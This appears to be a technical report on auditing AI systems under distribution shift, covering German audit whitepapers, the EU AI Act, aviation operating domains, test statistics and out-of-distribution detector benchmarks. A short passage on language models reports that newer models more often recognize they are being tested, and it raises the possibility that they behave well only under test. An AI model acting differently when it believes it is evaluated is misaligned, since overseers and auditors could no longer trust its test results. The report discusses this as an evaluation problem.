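# Testing AI generalization under distribution shift and quantifying predictive uncertainty

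## The audit problem and the whitepapers that posed it

Developers test an AI system on data they have already collected, then deploy it on data nobody has seen. An auditor who certifies the system claims that it will perform as well on the new data as it did in the test, or at least that it will flag the inputs it is likely to get wrong. In most of machine learning, predicting later performance from test results depends on the assumption that both sets of data come from the same distribution, and in practice that assumption often fails.

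In 2017 a team at Stanford University trained a neural network called CheXNet to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. In the first version of its work, the team randomly split a public collection of about 112,000 images into training data and validation data, which developers use to check a model as they build it. The images came from only about 31,000 patients, so many patients had images in both sets. A network can then do well in validation by recognizing a patient's ribs or implanted device, which doesn't help it diagnose new patients. The team later redid the split so that no patient had images in both sets.

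A system can also fail an audit when its data have been split correctly. *Towards Secure AI Systems* (von Twickel, 2023) reports a trial audit of a traffic-sign assistant with more than 99% accuracy on a standard set of German signs. The auditors looked at the source code, found three disjoint sets of images and passed the system on independence. They then required more than 90% accuracy in heavy rain, and the system failed, getting 2,031 of 2,580 signs right (78.7%). With that many images, the sampling error is less than two percentage points either way, so chance does not explain the shortfall. The independence check was fairly weak, because sets with no image files in common can still contain the same patients, as CheXNet's did.

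### The assumption and the ways it breaks

The IID (independent and identically distributed) assumption is that training, test and future data are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. The X-ray split violated independence, and the rain changed the distribution.

Write p(x, y) for the probability of meeting an input x together with its correct answer y. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, a white paper from the testing company TÜV Austria and its research partners, define the risk of a model f as its expected loss over this distribution:

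R(f) = ∫ p(x) ∫ L(f(x), y) p(y | x) dy dx

Here L is the penalty for answering f(x) when the right answer is y. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R is the error rate. Under the IID assumption, the average loss on held-out test data estimates R, and the estimate improves with more test data. If p changes between testing and use, more test data only give a more precise estimate of the expected loss under the old p.

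Such a change is a distribution shift: p_test(x, y) ≠ p_use(x, y). Since p(x, y) equals both p(y | x) p(x) and p(x | y) p(y), the shift can come from a change in any of these factors, and researchers distinguish three kinds.

- Covariate shift: p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. Rain alters the picture of a stop sign, but the sign still means stop.
- Label shift: p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. Take a diagnostic system that catches 90% of the sick and clears 90% of the healthy. If half the patients in the test data are ill, nine in ten of its positive results are correct. In a screening program where one person in a hundred is ill, about one in twelve is.
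- Concept shift: p(y | x) itself changes. When US cardiologists lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80 in 2017, a reading of 135/85 acquired a new correct label.

Real shifts usually combine covariate shift and concept shift. The distinction still matters to an auditor, because covariate shift can be detected in the inputs, whereas concept shift may be undetectable until somebody collects fresh labels.

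The auditor's other concern is whether the system can detect when its predictions are likely to be unreliable. It helps to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data. A blurred X-ray may fit two diagnoses equally well, and training on more X-rays of the same quality will not settle which one the patient has. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. A model trained without images from portable X-ray machines has this kind of uncertainty about them, and training on such images would reduce it. Distribution shift tends to raise epistemic uncertainty, but the model's stated confidence may not fall accordingly.

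### The 2021 whitepaper

Three German organizations published the two papers that put these problems before auditors in Germany. The BSI (Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik, not the British Standards Institution) is the German government's office for information security. The TÜV association represents the country's technical inspection companies, which are best known for checking cars. Fraunhofer HHI, the Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin, does applied research in fields that include machine learning. The three held a workshop on October 6, 2020, and in May 2021 the participants published the results as *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues, 2021), which surveys what an auditor of neural networks could and could not do at the time. A Fraunhofer HHI press notice with the same title (2021) presented the paper as a contribution to the EU's debate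 on AI regulation. The European Commission had published its draft AI Act in April 2021.

The paper discusses attacks on neural networks at far greater length than generalization under distribution shift, and the remarks relevant here are scattered across sections on other topics.

Berghoff and colleagues make the remark on the IID assumption while explaining why attackers can fool neural networks with tiny changes to an input. They treat random corruption of the input and deliberate attack as two forms of one underlying weakness. Unless the task space is very limited, they write, the assumption fails in practice sooner or later. For an auditor, this means that a good result on held-out data for any system with a broad task will eventually stop being reliable evidence, and nobody knows in advance when.

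One possible remedy, described in a section on changing environments, is for a model to reject inputs that lie far from known data and on which its certainty is low. The section notes that identifying such inputs can itself be hard, but does not discuss the problem further. It also covers models that keep learning during use, which must take in new information without losing old knowledge that still applies. Researchers had balanced these two goals well for simple models, but mathematical guarantees required very strong assumptions about how the environment changes.

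An alternative to testing was to prove that a system is robust. The easiest property to prove was pointwise robustness, which means that for a given input x₀ and a small radius ε, f(x) = f(x₀) for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε. Such a proof shows that no small disturbance of x₀ changes the answer, but it covers only the neighborhood of that one input. Showing that the whole system is robust would require a proof for every future input, which Berghoff and colleagues call infeasible in most practical applications. Methods with full guarantees also worked only for small and medium-sized networks. Most of them dealt with bounded changes to each element of the input, and work on other changes, such as rotations, had only just begun. These methods were far from covering a change like heavy rain on a camera image.

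The paper ends by recommending two strategies, to be pursued together. The first is to create favorable conditions by defining the task clearly, narrowing it, keeping the model simple and, in an extreme case, not using AI at all. The second is to invest in research until systems are safe under difficult conditions as well, for instance through better metrics, realistic simulations and detectors that reject suspect inputs. An auditor can demand only the first strategy today. Narrowing the task brings the IID assumption closer to true, but it also makes the system useful in fewer places, and somebody has to make sure that the system stays within its limits (called its operational design domain in automated driving).

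### The Certification Readiness Matrix

A second workshop, in October 2021, led to a second paper. *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus et al., 2022) proposes the Certification Readiness Matrix, a tool for tracking progress in AI auditing. Its rows cover the life of an AI system from planning to operation, followed by its embedding in an organization, a use case and the physical world. Its columns are seven technical aspects: security, safety, performance, robustness, interpretability, traceability and risk management. Each cell can hold a score from 0 (no audit is possible) to 10 (fully auditable).

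Distribution shift falls under the definition of robustness, which covers natural variations of the input, including situations that did not occur in training. Robustness was one of the four aspects where the authors saw the most work remaining, along with security, safety and interpretability. Traceability and risk management were furthest along, and performance partly so, because auditors could largely adapt their existing methods for ordinary software. The authors thought breakthroughs toward full auditability were unlikely in the near future.

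The scores deserve very little weight, as the authors warn. They assigned the scores by intuition, based on experience, after ten workshop talks whose speakers had never seen the matrix. The published version gives the highest score that any talk earned in each cell. A high score therefore means that one speaker showed a good approach for one application, and it does not describe the typical system.

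The table has no column for uncertainty. The topic comes up in the summary of a talk on camera systems for automated driving. The summary divides uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic but leaves open how much is tolerable. It also counts deliberate attacks as a cause of aleatoric uncertainty, which fits poorly with the usual meaning, since an attack is not randomness in the data. Neither whitepaper covers calibration, which is whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

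Berghoff and colleagues planned to work out full scoring rules within a year and then update the matrix, but the rules do not seem to have appeared. In June 2023, thirteen months later, von Twickel showed the matrix at a conference in Brussels, again without the scoring rules, and announced a third workshop, on generative AI, for that November. Fraunhofer HHI's own later overview, *Evaluation of the Quality of AI Systems*, which cites work from 2026, lists only the two whitepapers and describes the matrix as an initial concept.

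### What the BSI and the TÜV companies did next

The effort went into single applications instead, as the 2021 paper had recommended for a first step, and the traffic-sign audit was part of this work. It drew on a list of 50 generic requirements, including one that performance must respect "the allowed worst-case error". The auditors turned this requirement into the 90% limit for both heavy rain and images manipulated by an attacker. Accuracy on the manipulated images fell to 21.4%. Von Twickel does not explain why the limit is 90%, and a different limit could have reversed the verdict on rain.

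The BSI commissioned Fraunhofer HHI to develop test criteria for AI systems that read electrocardiograms. The BSI's project page, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Diagnostic and Prognosis Systems*, calls this a feasibility study and notes that no generally used testing tools are available. *Künstliche Intelligenz auf dem Prüfstand* ("Artificial intelligence under scrutiny"; Ma, Weicken and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting scheme, which assesses performance on unaltered data, robustness on disturbed data, uncertainty and explainability. To assess uncertainty, the tester runs the model several times, for example with randomly chosen parts of the network switched off (Monte Carlo dropout), and measures how much the answers vary. Each measurement that beats a reference value earns points, which the tester weights to suit the application and adds up.

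This goes further than the whitepapers did because it treats uncertainty as something to test. A wide spread of answers is a sign of uncertainty, but measuring the spread still does not establish that the stated confidence is right. Adding up points also lets a good result for explainability make up for a bad one on disturbed data, unless the tester requires a minimum score for each criterion.

In 2025, BSI published its *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* for banks and insurers, with suggested test methods and tools. According to the consultancy d-fine's page of the same name, the catalogue contains almost 100 criteria in ten areas, including security and robustness. A second BSI catalogue covers generative AI in public administration.

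The TÜV companies have developed separate approaches. In October 2025 TÜV Saarland published requirements for its test mark *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025) ("Tested AI application"), which oblige the operator to monitor the relevant aspects of performance during use and keep logs. TÜV Austria, whose staff contributed to both whitepapers, has the most developed answer to distribution shift. Schweighofer and colleagues require a statistical definition of the application domain, minimum performance requirements derived from the risk, and a statistical test on independent samples from that domain. In audits of real systems they have repeatedly found leaks between training and test data, poorly defined domains and missing controls for drift, so the CheXNet mistake is a common one.

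### The law behind the papers

Both whitepapers anticipated the EU's AI Act. In 2022, Berghoff and colleagues wrote that the draft's requirements were very high-level, and they expected auditors to need working methods within two to three years.

Article 15 matters most here. As adopted by the EU in 2024, it requires providers of high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it consistently throughout the system's life cycle. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use. They must also make the systems as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise in the operating environment, and may use backups or fail-safe plans to do so. If a system keeps learning after release, they must guard against feedback loops in which biased outputs become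 new inputs.

Article 15 sets no thresholds and mentions neither distribution shift nor calibration. For the traffic-sign assistant, an "appropriate" level of accuracy in heavy rain could be 90% or 99%. The requirement of consistent performance over the life cycle implies that the test must cover conditions beyond those in the training data, but whoever writes the test decides how far beyond.

The EU has postponed the AI Act's main obligations for high-risk systems, which were due in August 2026. The European Parliament adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in June 2026, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval at the end of that month. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, the obligations will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as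 those used in hiring or credit scoring, from December 2, 2027. AI in products that EU safety law already covers follows in August 2028. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated on October 21, 2026, confirms that the Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the EU has only bought itself time and left excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

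Time is useful to auditors because the technical detail is supposed to come from harmonized standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider who follows one of these standards is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. TÜV Austria (2023) complained that functional requirements such as robustness and reliability were getting too little attention in both the Act and the standards committees. In September 2025 Schweighofer and colleagues found that work on the standards was still under way and that there was no detailed scheme for assessing conformity. DIN, the German standards body, lists such a scheme, the *AI Conformity assessment framework*, as a project. It is unclear whether the standards will be ready by December 2027, and until they are, test bodies will have to keep choosing their own conditions and thresholds.

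## Defining the operating domain and testing performance in it and beyond it

Test bodies that choose their own conditions and thresholds must first write down where a system is supposed to work. Carmakers use an operational design domain (ODD) for this. Standard J3016 from the engineering association SAE International defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which an automated driving system is designed to function, including environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions. The ODD of a highway pilot might be divided highways in daylight, without snow, at up to 95 km/h. The auditor tests the system within this domain, and the manufacturer has to make sure that the system hands over to the driver outside it.

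### Two domains in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapted SAE's definition in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), but split the domain in two. The operational domain (OD) covers the whole system. For a camera-based landing aid, the OD would list the runways, weather and light in which the aid must work. EASA uses the term ODD only for the machine-learning part, meaning the model plus the ordinary software and hardware that prepare its inputs and process its outputs. The landing aid's ODD would add ranges for image brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the carmakers' ODD corresponds to EASA's OD, so anyone who audits in both industries could easily confuse the terms.

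The ODD need not match the OD. If the model performs poorly in haze, its designers can leave haze out of the ODD, and the pilot or another part of the system must then handle it. The ODD is occasionally wider than the OD, because training on more extreme values can improve performance on ordinary ones.

EASA also separates two ways an input can fall outside the ODD. An outlier lies beyond the range of at least one listed parameter, so a simple range check catches it. A novelty passes that check because it lies within every listed range, but it would have counted as outside if the ODD had included an overlooked parameter. For example, volcanic ash on a runway would be a novelty if nobody had thought to list ash.

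Even a good list of parameters is hard to cover with data. One method in EASA's guidance is to divide the range of each parameter into intervals and count the data points in every combination. Ten parameters with five intervals each give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations, and most will be empty in any realistic data set. The EU funded a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find workable methods. EASA managed it, and Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis did the research. The consortium published its *MLEAP Final Report* in May 2024. EASA had already concluded from the project's earlier results that developers must assess completeness case by case, using several methods and considerable expert judgment. In February 2026, Werner and colleagues found that EASA still prescribed no tools or methods for defining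 either domain. They proposed a tabular format and tried it on a collision-avoidance system. Research on coverage continues, for instance in *Verifiable ODD Coverage in AI-Based Systems* (2026).

None of this guidance is binding yet. On November 10, 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A second notice, for specific aviation domains, was due in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). On June 3, 2026, EASA published proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human supervision, and it took comments until August 12 (EASA, 2026). When EASA briefed Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that September,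 it presented both NPA 2025-07 and Issue 03 as proposals (EASA, 2026). Under Issue 02, EASA will not initially accept machine-learning components at the two highest assurance levels, which cover the functions whose failure would be most dangerous.

### From a list of conditions to a sampling procedure

A carmaker's ODD lists conditions without specifying how often each occurs. EASA's definition of an ODD includes the distribution of each parameter, but the developer has to work out how to describe it. The frequencies matter because accuracy is an average over inputs, so the same model's accuracy can differ greatly depending on the mix of inputs.

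TÜV Austria's audit catalog deals with this directly. It has been in development since 2019 and covers secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy. The functional part has 13 sections, from the definition of the use case to documentation. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) note in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* that the version described in 2021 is not public in full, so outsiders cannot check the details.

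The catalog requires a domain definition in three parts. The developer first describes how the data arise and the context in which the system will operate, then sets technical requirements for the inputs, such as photo resolution. These two parts let an informed person decide whether the system applies to a given case. The third part is a sampling procedure that somebody else could follow to draw independent test cases from the domain. This procedure fixes the reference distribution, which determines what any reported accuracy means.

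Schweighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a system that looks for scratches on painted metal parts, 80% of which are blue and 20% red. If the tester picks parts at random, a system that judges every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly scores 80%. If the tester picks equal numbers of each color, a system must judge at least 60% of the red parts correctly to score 80%.

The same arithmetic shows what a change in the mix can do after certification. Take a system with 85% accuracy on blue parts and 5% on red:

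- with 20% red parts, overall accuracy is 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 5% = 69%;
- with 50% red parts, it is 0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 5% = 45%.

The system's accuracy on each color has not changed. An auditor can report accuracy by color, so that each factory can calculate the overall accuracy for its own mix of colors, or require a minimum accuracy for each color, so that the mix doesn't affect whether the system meets the requirement. Both methods work only for groups that someone thought to record.

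A sampling procedure also resolves a conflict in EASA's guidance, under which data should be both complete and representative. Assessing performance under rare conditions takes many test cases, but a representative sample contains few of them. The tester can oversample the rare conditions and then weight the results by how often each condition occurs in use, provided those frequencies have been recorded.

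The definition's weak point is that it is written in words, which people will read slightly differently. Schweighofer and colleagues accept this and borrow from product liability law the idea of an "average informed user" whose reading counts. Two competent testers could still draw different samples. In practice, though, the auditors have found much cruder mistakes, such as developers training and testing a system only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland when they meant to use it throughout Europe, or using image filters to imitate operating conditions they had never photographed.

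### How many test cases are enough

Suppose the minimum performance requirement is 90% accuracy, and a system gets 94 of 100 independent test cases right. That may be luck. The binomial test asks how often a system with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would do at least this well:

p = Σ (from k = 94 to 100) C(100, k) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.117

A system that only just misses the requirement would get at least 94 of 100 test cases correct about 12% of the time. Auditors usually accept a 5% risk of passing an inadequate system, so a score of 94 of 100 does not pass. A score of 188 of 200 is also 94%, but it passes because the chance falls to 3.2%. The lowest passing scores are 96 of 100 and 188 of 200.

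A good system can fail the test. A system with a true accuracy of 94% would pass the 100-case test only about 28% of the time and the 200-case test about 58%. A developer who is confident in a product therefore has good reason to pay for more test cases.

Rare failures need far larger samples. If the failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that r is below 1 in 10,000, this chance must be at most 5% when r = 0.0001:

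n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than one in 10,000 cases, a tester needs about 30,000 cases without a failure. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 47,400 cases in all. For a failure rate of one in a billion, the tester needs three billion cases without a failure, which no test campaign will reach. The cases must also be independent, and 30,000 frames from a few hours of video amount to far fewer than 30,000 independent cases.

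Testing many subgroups also makes it more likely that at least one passes by luck. If a system is exactly at the threshold in each of 20 groups, and the auditor tests each group separately at the 5% level, that chance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. Each group must then pass at the 0.25% level, which raises the lowest passing score from 188 to 192 out of 200.

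An auditor needs the correction if the certificate will list the individual groups for which the system works. If the system must pass in all 20 groups to be certified, the correction is stricter than necessary. To certify a system that is inadequate for one group, the auditor would have to wrongly pass it in that group, and the chance of that is already at most 5%. The danger then is rejecting good systems. A system with 94% accuracy in every group would almost never pass 20 separate tests of 200 cases, even without the correction.

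Could theory replace some of this testing? EASA wants developers to put a bound on the generalization gap, the difference between the error during development and the error in operation. One classical bound, in the form that EASA gives, is

gap < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

with probability 1 − δ. Here N is the number of training examples, and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models of this type can label in every possible way. With ten training examples per unit of d, the bound is about 0.55, so a model with a 1% error in training could be wrong on 56% of new cases. Bringing the bound down to one percentage point would take about 124,000 examples per unit of d, and for a neural network d typically exceeds the number of weights. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for large models and points to bounds computed from a large test set, which leads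 back to counting test cases. All these calculations also assume that the new data come from the same distribution as the old.

### Predicting performance outside the tested distribution

Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, dropped that assumption. For a classifier h with two possible answers, a source distribution S on which it was tested and a target distribution T on which it will be used, they proved that

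error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

An auditor can measure the first term on labeled test data. The second term, ½ d(S, T), is the largest change between S and T in how often two models of the same type as h disagree. The auditor can estimate it from unlabeled inputs from both distributions. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on S and T that any single model of this type could achieve. If λ is large, no such model does well on both.

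Computing λ requires labels from the target, which the auditor lacks. Suppose that 30% of patients have readings between the old and new thresholds for high blood pressure, and that a model applies the old rule perfectly. The patients are the same, so d(S, T) is zero, and the model's error under the old rule is also zero. But the model is wrong about 30% of patients under the new rule. λ accounts for all of this error, because any model must be wrong about those patients under one rule or the other. The second term, ½ d(S, T), is also a problem for large neural networks. These models are flexible enough to disagree on exactly the inputs that are new, which pushes the term toward its maximum of 1 and leaves a bound of more than 100% error.

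Measured drops in accuracy are usually much smaller than the theory allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but models that did better on the old test sets also tended to do better on the new ones.

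Miller and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern across many models and several other shifts, including satellite and wildlife images, and called it *Accuracy on the Line*. If A is a model's accuracy and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, the models lie close to a line:

Φ⁻¹(A_new) = a × Φ⁻¹(A_old) + b

With a = 1 and b = −0.5, for example, a model with 90% accuracy on the old data should get 78% on the new data, and one with 95% should get 87%. An auditor can use the line to predict how a new model will perform under a known shift, but only after testing other models on labeled data from that shift. However, Miller and colleagues found that the correlation was weak for some artificial image corruptions and for tissue samples from different hospitals. Auditors of medical AI have to worry about shifts like the one between hospitals.

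Other methods estimate accuracy without labels from the new distribution. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg et al., 2022) uses the model's own confidence. If the model gets 900 of 1,000 labeled images right, the tester picks a threshold that the model's confidence exceeds on 900 of the 1,000. If its confidence exceeds that threshold on only 740 of 1,000 new images, the estimated accuracy is 74%. In the paper's experiments, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. The paper also proves that no such method can work in general without assumptions about the shift. With the blood pressure rule, the inputs don't change, so the estimate wouldn't change either.

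*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek et al., 2022) measures how often pairs of models give the same answer, which takes no labels. When models' accuracy on shifted data is linearly related to their accuracy on the original data, their agreement tends to follow nearly the same line. However, models with the same blind spots agree on wrong answers. This matters because developers now often fine-tune several models from one large pretrained model. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (Saxena et al., 2024) reports that the method can still work on such models. It worked reliably only when each copy started with a different random final layer, not when the copies differed in the order or selection of their training data.

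The correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data is also less dependable than it looked. Sanyal and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the Wrong Line*, showed that wrong labels in the training data, combined with many irrelevant input features, can reverse it, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on shifted data. Larger data sets did not fix this and sometimes made it worse. Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for subsets in which the correlation is reversed, and some of the subsets they found made up more than half of the test set. The overall correlation was still positive because it averaged over very different images. An auditor can reasonably use estimates based on this correlation to decide where to collect labels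 first, but not to certify a system under a shift for which nobody has labels.

### The dispute over testable requirements

Auditors can run these tests only if someone sets a level to test against. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023) argues that the draft AI Act demands a huge volume of documentation without defining any testable level of quality. It calls certifying inadequately assessed systems on this basis "at best naive and at worst grossly negligent." It also argues that the phrase "sufficiently representative" is meaningless for test data unless the tester draws the data at random from a well-defined distribution after training has ended. Doms works for TÜV Austria, which sells audits of this kind, though this commercial interest does not invalidate the statistical argument.

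The charge is slightly overstated. Article 9 of the adopted Act does require providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, but providers choose the thresholds, and a lenient provider can set them low. A law that covers both exam grading and medical devices could hardly set a single figure, so it is more sensible to set levels in standards for particular applications.

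Nessler and colleagues also reject fixed test sets for certification, because they expect information about the tests to leak into training eventually. Fixed benchmarks are cheap, anyone can repeat them, and they test competing products on the same cases. Results from Recht and colleagues suggest that years of reuse had done little harm to the ranking of image classifiers. But the same models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on new ImageNet pictures, and a drop that large would turn many passes into failures. A fixed benchmark can therefore help a buyer choose between two systems, but it is poor evidence that either exceeds 90% accuracy in use.

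A better reply to Nessler and colleagues is that auditors should also examine how a developer built the system. No random test will establish a failure rate of one in a billion, and an auditor could have found the shared patients in CheXNet's data by checking how the team split the images, but not by looking at the score. Process audits can be difficult, however. Autischer and colleagues used the Fraunhofer AI Assessment Catalogue to try to certify an open-source system that recognizes emotions in faces. The catalog gave the assessment a clear structure but was cumbersome and slow to use, and the system no longer had a development team to supply missing information. The system itself still has to be tested, because a process audit can show why a test result deserves trust but cannot supply the result.

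### Language models without a fixed domain

General-purpose language models fit this scheme badly, because nobody can write a sampling procedure for everything people might ask. A company that uses a model for one task can narrow the domain. For example, a bank could define its assistant's domain as customers' questions about card payments and draw test cases from recent conversations. The developer of the underlying model can't narrow the domain this way, so it tests a selection of situations and hopes that good behavior will carry over to others.

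Good performance on a test does not always carry over to other situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) reports experiments in training older versions of Anthropic's Claude models to behave well. Training on cases similar to those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved scores on that test but not results in separate audits. Training the models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a rather different task, cut misbehavior on the same test to about zero. An auditor who sees only a high score therefore cannot tell whether the model behaves well in general or was trained on cases like those in the test. The auditor also needs to know what the developer trained on, and needs test situations that the developer has never seen.

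A model may also behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that newer Claude models more often said that they were being tested. If such a model also misbehaves less in a test than its predecessors did, the improvement may be real, or the model may behave well only when it recognizes a test. In the second case, the test inputs come from a different distribution than the inputs in ordinary use, even if the auditor has copied every visible detail of a real task. Comparing runs in which the model mentions testing with runs in which it does not is a useful check, though a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Repeating one scenario would give a more precise rate of misbehavior for that scenario but hardly any information about others.

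## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and drift during use

Even if an auditor samples the operating domain carefully, the system will eventually receive an input from outside that domain. OOD detection is meant to flag such inputs individually. Drift monitoring analyzes many inputs together and can detect changes too small to notice in any one of them.

### From a score to a safe action

The developer of an OOD detector first picks a score s(x) that should be higher for unfamiliar inputs. They then compute this score on validation data from the operating domain and set a threshold, often so that 95% of these inputs score below it. In use, the system accepts inputs that score below the threshold and falls back on a safe action for the rest, such as handing control of a car to the driver or sending an X-ray to a radiologist. A 95% threshold causes false alarms on about 5% of normal inputs. The share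 of OOD inputs that the detector catches depends on the score, and developers cannot measure that share using only normal validation data.

The simplest scores use a classifier's confidence. A classifier computes a number L_c, called a logit, for each class c and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. One score is 1 − max_c p(c | x), which is high when the most likely class has a low probability. The energy score, −log Σ_c exp(L_c), uses the logits directly. These scores are weak because uncertainty about which known class is right differs from uncertainty about whether the input belongs to any of them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a classifier for cats and dogs may be confident about an airplane if the picture contains features that separate cats from dogs. Across 14 image models, confidence-score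 thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images also accepted more than 60% of out-of-distribution images on average.

Distance scores use the features e(x), the numbers from which the network's last layer computes its answer. The best-known one is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

s(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of class c in the training data, and Σ describes how the features vary around these averages. The distance doesn't help if the network never learned features that distinguish the new objects from the training classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used the distance to detect dogs. This method did barely better than chance because the dogs' features overlapped with the cats'.

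Density scores model the distribution p(x) of normal inputs and flag improbable ones, using s(x) = −log p(x). This matches the definition used by Schweighofer and colleagues, in which x is OOD if p(x) is at most some small ε. But improbable inputs do not always come from a different distribution. In an example from Li and colleagues, normal values follow a bell curve around 0 and OOD values follow one of the same width around 2. The exact density ranks a random OOD value as more suspicious than a random normal one 86% of the time. Treating larger values as more suspicious raises this to 92%. If the OOD values were centered on −2 instead, that rule would be right only 8% of the time, and the normal data doesn't show which side they will come from.

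Reconstruction scores use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input with an encoder f and rebuilds it with a decoder g. The score is the error ‖x − g(f(x))‖², which should be large for inputs unlike the training data. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, warn that an autoencoder can rebuild some OOD inputs so well that they pass as normal.

### Benchmark results on near and far data

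Researchers usually test a detector on a mixture of normal inputs and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs taken from another data set. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random normal one, so a detector that guesses at random gets 50%. The AUROC requires no threshold and is the same whichever class counts as positive.

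FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, does depend on which inputs count as positive. Li and colleagues count normal inputs as positive, as do Lee and Kang (2026) in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, so their FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of normal inputs. If OOD inputs were positive, FPR95 would be the share of normal inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, treat the inputs that a detector should reject as the positive class, and Mittag and colleagues give anomalies the higher scores. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define FPR95 without naming the positive class, which makes their figures hard to compare with others.

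Lee and Kang tested 11 detectors on 11 networks for ImageNet and on six network designs for CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They averaged the results separately for near OOD data, which resemble the normal data, and far OOD data, such as pictures of textures. Each cell gives AUROC / FPR95 in percent.

| Detector | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
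|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 77.2 / 73.2 | 85.2 / 53.6 | 78.1 / 78.9 | 75.0 / 83.6 |
| Energy | 71.8 / 73.4 | 78.5 / 56.7 | 78.5 / 78.2 | 77.0 / 81.9 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 79.9 / 64.0 | 92.3 / 34.4 | 75.4 / 82.3 | 81.2 / 68.9 |
| VarRatio | 82.0 / 60.4 | 93.8 / 29.5 | 76.5 / 80.5 | 82.8 / 68.9 |

Mahalanobis++ is the Mahalanobis distance computed after scaling all feature vectors to the same length. VarRatio, Lee and Kang's own score, also accounts for how much the distances to different classes vary. Even VarRatio accepts 60% of near OOD images on ImageNet, and on CIFAR-100 every detector accepts more than three-quarters of them.

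The averages also don't show how much results differ between networks. The energy score's AUROC ranges from 52.5% to 90.4% across the ImageNet networks, so a detector's published results are weak evidence of how well it will work with another model. An auditor has to test the detector with the model it will monitor.

### Gains that disappear on new data

Some developers fit their detector to some images from an OOD data set and then validate it on others from the same set. Lee and Kang showed that this check can be badly misleading. They fitted simple linear detectors to the features of normal and OOD images, then measured the AUROC on new images from an OOD data set used in fitting and on a data set they had held out entirely.

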